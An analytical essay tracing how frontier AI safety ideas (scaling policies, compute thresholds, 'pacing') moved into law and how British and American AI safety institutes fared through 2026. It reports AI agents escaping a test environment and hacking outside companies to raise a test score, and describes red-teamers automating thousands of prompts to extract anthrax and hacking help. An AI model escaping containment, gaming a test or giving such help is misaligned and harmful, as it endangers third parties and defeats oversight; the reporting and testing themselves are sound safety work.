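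Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, studied who wrote 230,737 papers cited by intergovernmental bodies such as the UN and the World Bank. They sorted the papers into 23 fields and divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors. In every field, fewer than 5% of the cited authors accounted for 30% of the cited work.

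AI was one of the least concentrated fields. In climate modelling, 258 people, or 0.62% of the cited authors, produced 30% of the cited work, and many of them wrote papers together. In data science and AI, it took 3.5% of the cited authors to produce the same share, and the 300 most cited had no clear core of collaborators. This counts against the idea that a tiny circle of scientists supplies the world's AI policy. But the category covers all of data science, most of which has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and the data end in 2023, before many government AI offices existed.

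The database also misses much of what people in AI safety write. Asatani and colleagues kept only papers they could match to Scopus, an index of mainly journal and conference publications, which would exclude posts on the Alignment Forum. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Suh and Byrne that preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, made up 5% of the research cited in AI policy documents in 2015 and 40% in 2024.

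Papers seem more likely to be cited in policy documents when officials know their authors. Asatani and colleagues paired 2,450 climate papers by the most influential scientists with papers by others on nearly the same topic. Policy documents cited 50% of the first group and 28% of the second. The pairing didn't control for quality, so the influential scientists may have written better papers. Over a third of them had also helped write reports for the UN's climate panel, so some may have been citing their own work.

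Governments also rely heavily on each other. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026), in *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*, studied 1.2 million documents from all areas of policy, published between 2000 and 2024, that cited at least one source. Of these, 52% cited only governments, think tanks and international bodies. Of the academic works cited in the rest, 43% had at least one author based in the United States. African governments took only 13% of their policy references from their own countries, compared with 73% for a group of mainly Western European countries. If AI policy follows the same pattern, an idea that a few specialists get into a British or American report could reach dozens of other governments without the specialists meeting anyone there.

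### Evidence sent to American regulators

Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 comments submitted to 40 AI consultations by US federal agencies and used language models to find and classify the sources cited in them. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from companies. This doesn't fit one theory of regulatory capture, which predicts that companies will overwhelm officials with technical material that only companies can produce. Wei's interviewees also hardly mentioned this tactic.

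However, companies may leave citing sources to their trade associations, which cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies did. A company can also describe its own models without citing anything, and officials may value such a description more than a reference to a published paper.

Of 779 commenters, 38 made 55% of all references to an organisation's own work. They included 13 civil society groups, 10 companies and 9 universities, so self-citation is not limited to industry. It could lead officials to count the same evidence twice, if they read a think tank's report and then see it cited in the think tank's comment.

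### What the texts leave out

Two organisations can use the same words without any contact. They may have read the same newspaper, or the government may have supplied the words in its questionnaire, as the Commission did in 2020. Dates would help to tell these cases apart. If an unusual phrase appears in one group's paper, then in a ministry's draft a month after the two met, contact is a likely explanation. If fifty organisations start using the phrase in the same week, they probably got it from the news.

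Consultations don't record everyone's views equally either. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares AI consultations in three countries and finds that the mix of respondents depended partly on how each government asked for comments. Tran and colleagues narrowed their sample further by excluding 10,452 attachments shorter than two pages, about 80% of them from individuals, because such comments rarely contain much evidence. *The Dragon’s Global AI Dream* (2025) uses Chinese news reports to trace coalitions on AI, but the Chinese press may not print disagreement with the government.

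Officials can also add citations after they have made up their minds. Tran and colleagues describe an analysis by Love of 854 American federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they were rejecting, apparently to show a court that they had considered them. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger likewise warn that governments may cite evidence for symbolic reasons. Comparing successive drafts would be the best check. If a proposal was already in the first draft and the supporting paper was not cited until the third, the paper didn't inspire the proposal, though it may have helped officials defend it.

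Private advice is the hardest to trace because it may leave no text. The signed US order of June 2026, for example, does not show that some industry officials had wanted the government to have less time with new models.

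## Three ideas followed from proposal to policy

Private advice often leaves traces in acknowledgements, footnotes and lists of draft reviewers. Process tracing uses these traces to follow one idea through the documents in which it appears. The researcher dates each appearance, finds out who had contact with whom beforehand, and then looks for other explanations for the trail. For example, two groups may have invented the idea separately, or officials may already have wanted the policy and picked up a convenient proposal.

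Evidence helps us choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a ministry borrowed an idea from a research group or came up with it independently. The researcher then finds that the ministry's paper uses the group's unusual name for the idea. If that would happen 80% of the time with borrowing and 10% of the time without it, the probability of borrowing rises from 50% to about 89%. A sentence saying that AI should be safe would leave the probability unchanged, since any ministry would write one.

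### Frontier safety policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals, the testing team that later became METR, published its general proposal for such policies. But Anthropic (2023) wrote that its commitments followed a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and Anthropic's announcement credited ARC Evals with originating it. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) thanks Christiano for much of the content, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

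In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls developing the idea of responsible scaling policies with METR in 2023 and pitching it. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, so he already had a close connection to the company.

In METR's proposal, a good policy states which dangerous capabilities a developer could not yet handle, what protections it has, which tests would give early warning, what it will do if a model fails them, and how outsiders can check. For example, if a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon, the developer could not build anything more capable until its security was good enough to stop thieves from copying the model, and could not release the model until it could stop users from getting such help.

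METR hoped responsible scaling policies would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, because development would stop only if tests found something. Some readers feared that governments would accept the policies instead of regulating. METR edited the post on 26 October to say that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. In *Responsible Scaling Policies*, elifland (2023) lists posts from the debate, including one that calls the policies "pauses done right" and another that calls them "risk management done wrong".

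Anthropic based its version on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed its then-current models at level 2 and defined level 3 as models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models reached a level before the safeguards for that level were in place.

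#### From one company to an international promise

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, listed "responsible capability scaling" first among nine practices for AI companies. The practice involved setting thresholds in advance, specifying safeguards for each one, and preparing to pause. It is hard to believe that Britain came up with the idea independently, since the name is nearly the same as METR's and there is evidence of contact. METR's September post linked to a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and a press release from a California state senator, both discussing responsible scaling. Christiano also sat on the panel that reviewed the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit.

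Political convenience probably explains the speed. Donelan had asked companies in September to publish their safety policies before the summit, and six did so on the day the British paper came out, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Officials needed a way for readers to compare the policies. A framework that companies would write themselves also suited a government that said it was not mandating anything. But the British paper did more than summarize what companies were already doing, because it also called for them to tell governments when a model reached a threshold.

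In May 2024, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France. They included the main American companies, Zhipu.ai of China, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Samsung. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. More companies had accepted a duty to stop, at least on paper. But each could choose its own thresholds and define them by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk or the safeguards in place. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, which would have limited that freedom.

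#### Into law

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gave the idea legal weight for the first time. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding duties. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Under that chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*), a signatory goes ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This preserves the duty to stop, but the company decides what counts as acceptable, and the EU AI Office can only question that standard afterwards.

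The nine chairs and vice-chairs named on that chapter include Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung of GovAI. Both co-wrote the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues on testing before release, which had 21 authors. They had contact with the group that produced the early proposals, but they shared the work on the chapter with seven others and took comments from companies and civil society over several drafts.

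California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no such ban. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), large developers must write their own safety framework, publish and implement it, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, or face civil penalties. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

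The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. Between the two bills, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their report favoured transparency. The content may have changed because of that advice, or the sponsors may simply have learned from the veto of SB 1047 what the governor would sign. The second explanation would be learning by bargaining in Dunlop and Radaelli's terms. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom offered the law as a blueprint for other states.

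New York followed a similar course more quickly. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

#### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its policy. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic kept its existing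 safeguards and added a published list of non-binding safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

The company gave several reasons. If it stopped while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace. The highest levels of security might be impossible for one company to achieve. The tests also hadn't worked as hoped. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It is hard to ask competitors or governments to act on a threshold when nobody can say whether a model has crossed it.

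Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewriting. His reasons differ somewhat from the company's. The official text cites a collective action problem, but he says he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He stresses that strict rules had bad effects inside the company, including pressure on its risk assessments. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that if reaching a threshold would trigger a pause, the company has a reason not to declare that a model has reached it.

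This looks like the behaviour Haas expected of experts, since the people who designed the tool publicly admitted that part of it had failed. It also fits the company's interest, because Anthropic dropped the promise shortly before it might have become expensive to keep. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and that he saw no way to meet the matching security standard in time without something like a pause of perhaps several years.

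Karnofsky says he had pushed for the change for about a year, so he began around February 2025. Anthropic first activated its level 3 safeguards that May, and the long uncertainty over biological risk that he cites came later. So some of his evidence came after he had made up his mind, though he had been advising the company on the policy since about autumn 2024 and may have already seen other problems.

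Observers also disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Its first policy allowed it to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, but the second version, in October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund, who write for GovAI, therefore thought a pause had always been unlikely, and came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi treats the change as a breach of trust. Many readers had understood the promise as binding, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

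Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so no law prevented it from rewriting its better-known policy. It had done so four more times by July 2026, according to the version list in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Date | Document | If safeguards are not ready | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | The company pauses training or delays release | Its own promise |
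| October 2023 | British paper | Companies have preparations to pause | Suggestion |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Companies do not develop or deploy the model | Voluntary promise |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | A signatory proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable | Optional way of meeting binding duties |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | The company follows its own published framework | Law with penalties |
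| December 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in California | Law with penalties |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's version 3.0 | The company reports the risk and may proceed | Its own promise |

The draft Great American AI Act would make the state rules federal and easier to enforce, according to Leicht. The bill that two members of Congress introduced in November goes further because it would require government review, not just the company's own, before a finished model is released.

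Many of the people who developed the idea were still working on it three years later, and their acknowledgements and job moves leave little doubt that it spread through personal ties. Lawmakers were more willing to require companies to write a policy than to require them to stop. Company resistance could explain this, and so could the weakness of the tests, since a legislature can easily check whether a company has published a document but not whether a model is too dangerous to build. The main exception is the EU Code, which kept the duty to stop. If company interest alone had decided the outcome, that duty would probably have disappeared there too.

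### Compute thresholds

A law on advanced AI has to define which models it covers, and one way is to set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of pieces of text it trains on. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion pieces of text needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ and the one in President Biden's 2023 order was 10²⁶, so this model would fall under the European rules but not the American ones.

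Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach the European threshold in about 29 days and the American one in about 290 days.

#### Who proposed them

AI companies were among the first to propose such a threshold. In May 2023, *Governance of superintelligence*, by Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders, proposed that an international authority oversee projects above some level of capability or of resources such as compute. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* discussed using training compute to define which models to regulate. Anderljung and his 23 co-authors came from GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several universities and think tanks. In December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting Biden's order.

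The order, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the resulting models, and how the models performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it set a lower threshold of 10²³. EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ that December. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model above that threshold counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise, and the provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The negotiators chose the European threshold in closed talks, so it is harder to say who suggested it.

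SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all use the same figure as Biden's order, 10²⁶. Nothing in the science of AI singles out that number, so copying is by far the most likely explanation. The state bills copied mainly the number. They left out the order's duty to report training runs to the federal government and its lower threshold for biological models, which was perhaps the part most directly aimed at a particular danger.

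#### Why the number was easy to adopt

A company can estimate training compute before training starts, without any testing, and an outsider can roughly check the estimate from the number of chips and how long they ran. A compute threshold also doesn't require agreement on what makes a model dangerous, and Anthropic's experience with capability thresholds shows how much easier that makes it to use. Because the threshold exempts nearly everyone, most software companies had little reason to fight it. Specialists in compute policy, rather like an instrument constituency, were ready to help anyone who wanted to use it.

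Convenience also mattered, because no known model had reached 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 and the American threshold therefore imposed no requirements on existing products. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about 2 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold. Wei's interviewees said that companies tried to get the European threshold raised. The companies failed, which is some evidence that industry did not choose the numbers.

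#### What happened to the objections

Critics said from the start that the amount of compute used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, and they can also improve a finished model or let it reason for longer when it answers. Hooker had sat on the same British review panel as Christiano, so officials were already consulting experts who disagreed on this question.

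In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the usual defence, that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, not as a measure of risk. The EU's rules partly follow this reasoning, since the Commission can change the threshold and designate a model below it.

Newsom used the critics' argument when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He later signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model by the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a state agency must review the definitions every year. The revenue test protects small companies but does not address small dangerous models, which had been Newsom's stated worry. Legislators seem to have responded to the objection about financial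 costs instead.

A newer complaint is that a fixed compute threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. In October 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI czar, attacked a draft federal bill that would regulate models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic wrote the bill and that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

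The arithmetic supports his argument in the long run. If a training run of that size costs $20 million now and the price halves every two years, it will cost $2.5 million in six years. A revenue test like California's, or a threshold that rises with the technology, would solve most of this problem. Companies that offer such models in Europe are already subject to the 10²⁵ threshold.

President Trump revoked Biden's order, but its compute threshold is now in the laws of two states. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith would have expected a new president to revoke the order. The threshold's survival is easier to explain if it had become a convenient drafting tool for people who agreed on little else.

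### Pacing the frontier

The idea of slowing AI development predates 2026. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, and METR proposed a conditional one. The version that chief executives took up dates from 28 July 2026, when AI company employees published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

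The signatories were concerned with automated development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Within a day, CNN presented this as a call for the slowdown itself in the headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), although the article quotes the statement's line about tools to "deliberately pace" development.

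Just before this, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its training because of the episode, and that Altman later said the world might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, and Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes its endorsement.

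The incident may have caused the statement or only helped it along. A week is a short time for employees of rival companies to agree on a text and collect more than a thousand names. A draft dated before 21 July would settle the question. Amodei, at least, had already complained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions move far too slowly for AI.

#### From a statement to a plan

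Amodei's mid-September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that the leading companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work inside their offices to confirm the slowdown. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a hostile column, quotes him asking the government to mediate or at least enable the companies' talks, because competitors who agree on how fast to develop products may break antitrust law. He also wanted Congress to require transparency and outside audits. Within a day, Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement for evaluators, and Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that Elon Musk was broadly supportive.

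The essay relates to the first idea. In February Anthropic had given up its promise to pause alone, arguing that stopping made sense only if others did too. Williams and Freund had replied that, by this logic, the company ought to push harder for regulation, and in September its chief executive did so. That makes the February explanation more believable, though it doesn't show that the company would accept a pause that hurt it.

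A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), turned the appeal into a proposal for legislation. Amodei suggested mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The idea became more detailed as it developed, which is unusual among the cases here, and it narrowed from slowing development in general to delaying one use of new models.

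#### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks answered the September essay within days. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that his main question was why companies need Washington's permission to slow down. He accused them of wanting to form a cartel, questioned METR's independence from Anthropic, and said that if the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, it would prove they were seeking regulatory capture. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Sacks would rather discipline AI through product liability, which makes companies pay for the damage their products do. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he called the fears "a panic".

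Sacks had made the charge long before anyone proposed pacing. Freedom Bunker's admiring *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) dates his suspicion of an "agenda" to May 2025 and his accusation of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" to October 2025. In August 2026 he compared a plan for testing models before release to queuing at a driving-licence office. His objection to the September essay therefore wasn't a response to its contents alone, though it may still be right.

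The best argument for it is that audits would take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits cost $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Liability, by contrast, rises with the harm a product does, and Townhall points out that the September essay didn't mention liability. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, so it had reason to want fewer competitors.

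But audits keep start-ups out of the market only if the threshold is low enough to cover them. Under California's revenue test, the company with $10 million would pay nothing. Anthropic's own policy is that regulators should try to spare smaller developers. The draft that Sacks attacked in October is more worrying, if Anthropic did write it, because it uses the lower of the two familiar thresholds. As Asianet Newsable notes, a slowdown could also hurt Anthropic by giving rivals time to catch up. Investors would have to take that into account.

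Sacks's alternative also has a weakness. He thinks a company that can't control its technology should stop. Anthropic had promised something close to that until February, when it dropped the promise because it expected others not to follow. Sacks seems to expect the same of China, since he warned that it would race ahead if American companies paused.

As of early December 2026, no law requires anyone to pace AI development. President Trump has rejected stronger guardrails, saying the industry already has enough regulation. Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a separate, broader bill in September to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI. The six companies' voluntary accord covers auditors, not the speed of development.

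### How the three compare

| | Frontier safety policies | Compute thresholds | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main carriers | An evaluator, a funder's co-founder and one company, then summits and state advocates | Think tanks and company researchers, then people drafting laws | Company employees, then chief executives |
| Speed | Five weeks to a government paper, about two years to law | About five months from OpenAI's proposal to a US order | Under four months to a legislative plan, no law yet |
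| What changed on the way | The duty to stop weakened, except in the EU Code | The number survived while the duties attached to it varied | A call for tools became a plan for delays and powers to block training |
| Effect on law | EU Code, SB 53, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, SB 53, RAISE Act, a revoked US order | None |

Of the three ideas, pacing has had the most powerful supporters but the least legal effect. Timing may be one reason. Cross found that experts have more influence while people are still settling the terms of a debate. In 2023 few politicians had a position on AI, and an idea could get from a small team's draft to a government paper before anyone organised against it. By the time Amodei wrote about pacing, his main critic had been attacking his company's motives for more than a year.

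An idea's content also affects whether it becomes law. The two ideas that became law require companies to publish a document or count something, but mostly let them decide whether to continue. Pacing would temporarily take that decision away from them. What happened to the release bans in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act suggests how hard it is to get such a law past a governor, even in states where safety advocates are strong.

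## How government AI offices gained and lost their ties

A government that wants the power to block dangerous models, as Amodei proposed in November 2026, needs people who can identify them. Between 2023 and 2025, Britain, the United States, China and the European Union all set up bodies that might do this. The British and American ones are easiest to compare, because their governments announced them at the same summit and both set out to test the same companies' models. Three years later, other governments were copying the British institute, while the American office had no permanent director and published very little.

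### Britain

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalls them saying that the pace of development surprised even them, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. His government created the Frontier AI Taskforce and, that November, the AI Safety Institute. The companies had therefore helped make the case for a body that would inspect them. Sunak said the institute was needed because companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

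The institute has about 100 staff, who come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director, was a senior AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down offers worth millions from AI companies. People who give up that much money were probably worried about AI before they joined. This makes them hard to influence with money, but an office full of such people may also be slow to notice if the worry is exaggerated.

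Much of their work is trying to make models misbehave. In one session, four testers asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it answered in full. The team also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The testers tell the company what they found, and the company tries to fix it and reports back. Other tests measure how skilled models are. One is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours, and recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI complete it much faster.

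The institute has no legal right to any of these models, and companies don't tell its researchers how they trained them. It depends on the companies' consent, which it has mostly had so far. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. In return, companies learn about weaknesses in their models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their latest models list several weaknesses that the British testers found, and none that the Americans found.

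The institute says it has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, which is some evidence that its dependence on access has not made it lenient. But it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders can't check whether the private findings are worse than the public ones.

Its leaders have ties to the companies too. Ian Hogarth, its chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The company's value has since risen from about $4 billion to perhaps $900 billion, so he gave up a large gain. The sale dealt with the conflict of interest and let the government keep someone who knew the industry.

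The institute has had steady political support. A Conservative government founded it, and the Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept it, but renamed it and told it not to work on bias or free speech. Jade Leung is both its technology chief and the prime minister's adviser, so its findings can reach him quickly. Transformer reports that it also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. Heclo would have expected the institute to survive the change of government, since a new government that wants to understand AI has few other people to ask.

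### The United States

The American institute had less money from the start. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its founding director resigned soon after President Trump returned to office, and the institute did not take part in the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025.

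In May 2025 the administration had not obviously decided to drop the word "safety". Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release that kept the word and most of the institute's duties. Within days the Commerce Department chose the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead, but FedScoop judged the primary role to be more or less the same.

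CAISI then gained ties to companies. In May 2026 it announced agreements with three more developers, and it renegotiated its older agreements to match the new administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. According to NIST, developers often give CAISI's testers versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so the testers can see what the model is capable of. Staff from other agencies join some of the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The new administration disliked talk of AI safety, but it ended up with wider access to unreleased models than the administration that founded the institute.

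#### Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, but he lasted only four days. He had seemed an ideal broker because he knew the companies' engineers and methods, and CAISI needed both. Anthropic, however, was in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security".

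*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an article on a conservative news site, gives the administration's account. A Commerce Department official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman said that Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, would bring the scientific leadership CAISI needed. By this account, the department picked Fall while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join, and Anthropic had nothing to do with it.

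According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post gave another reason, that the White House had Burns removed after realising he used to work for Anthropic. The reversal took only four days, which makes this more believable than a sudden preference for a different kind of scientist. The department must have known about his last job when it hired him, so the most likely explanation is that people elsewhere in the government objected.

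They seem to have objected to Anthropic in particular. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI manager, was still CAISI's head of AI safety that summer. If the White House had wanted to remove people with company ties, or people from the AI safety community, he would have been an obvious target. But his job is less prominent than the director's, so he may have attracted less attention.

The measures of brokerage described earlier would not have shown the problem, because they count every connection as an advantage. When two of a broker's contacts are fighting, each may see the broker as belonging to the other side. Burns would have had the same number of ties in January as in April, but they would have been much more useful to him before the quarrel with the Pentagon.

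CAISI kept its ties to companies after his removal. Less than two weeks after the department named Fall, it announced the three new agreements, and CAISI continued testing Anthropic's models. Ties based on signed agreements apparently don't depend much on who the director is. Recruitment may suffer more, because few people know how to test the most advanced models without having worked for one of the companies that build them, and any of those companies could be the next to fall out with the White House.

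Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, says both that Fall resigned and that the White House ousted him. The evidence that anyone forced Fall out is much weaker than it is for Burns. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, became acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

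#### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they carried out the president's new order on AI security. The story, summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible. A White House spokeswoman didn't deny it and said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

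No official document confirms the instruction, but members of both parties took the reports seriously. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish where possible because outside researchers build on its findings (Budd 2026). Khanna asked in August for the specific reasons.

The halt was not complete. On 17 July CAISI released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that the Chinese model was probably the most capable that anyone could freely download. Later that month CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting to hack. Both assessments concern foreign models, so the instruction may have applied mainly to American ones. According to Khanna, CAISI stopped publishing its findings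 on propaganda and censorship even for Chinese models, though the administration's own AI plan had asked it to publish them where appropriate.

There can be a good reason for secrecy, since a report on how a model helps with hacking may also help hackers. The British institute withholds findings too. The order could also have spared companies embarrassment, but regulatory capture doesn't explain it very well, because OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. A company might prefer one federal tester it knows to fifty state laws, and would then have reason to want that tester to look credible.

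#### Testing without influence

The events of 12 June showed that CAISI's findings could have little influence on the government. Officials telephoned Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, because of an unspecified national security concern. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic was puzzled because the Commerce Department's own testing of Fable had found no significant concerns. The capabilities that worried officials were also present in OpenAI's best model.

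The decision came from outside CAISI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Amazon had taken its worries about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Fall held technical meetings. Transformer, which wants CAISI to have more power, concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

Officials may have learned something from Amazon that CAISI's tests had missed, so ignoring the tests wasn't necessarily foolish. Even so, the episode is hard to reconcile with Haas's theory. Leaders were uncertain, the problem was new and technical, and the government employed specialists who had just examined the model. Haas expected experts to have the most influence under those conditions, but here the influence came from a large company and a few senior officials.

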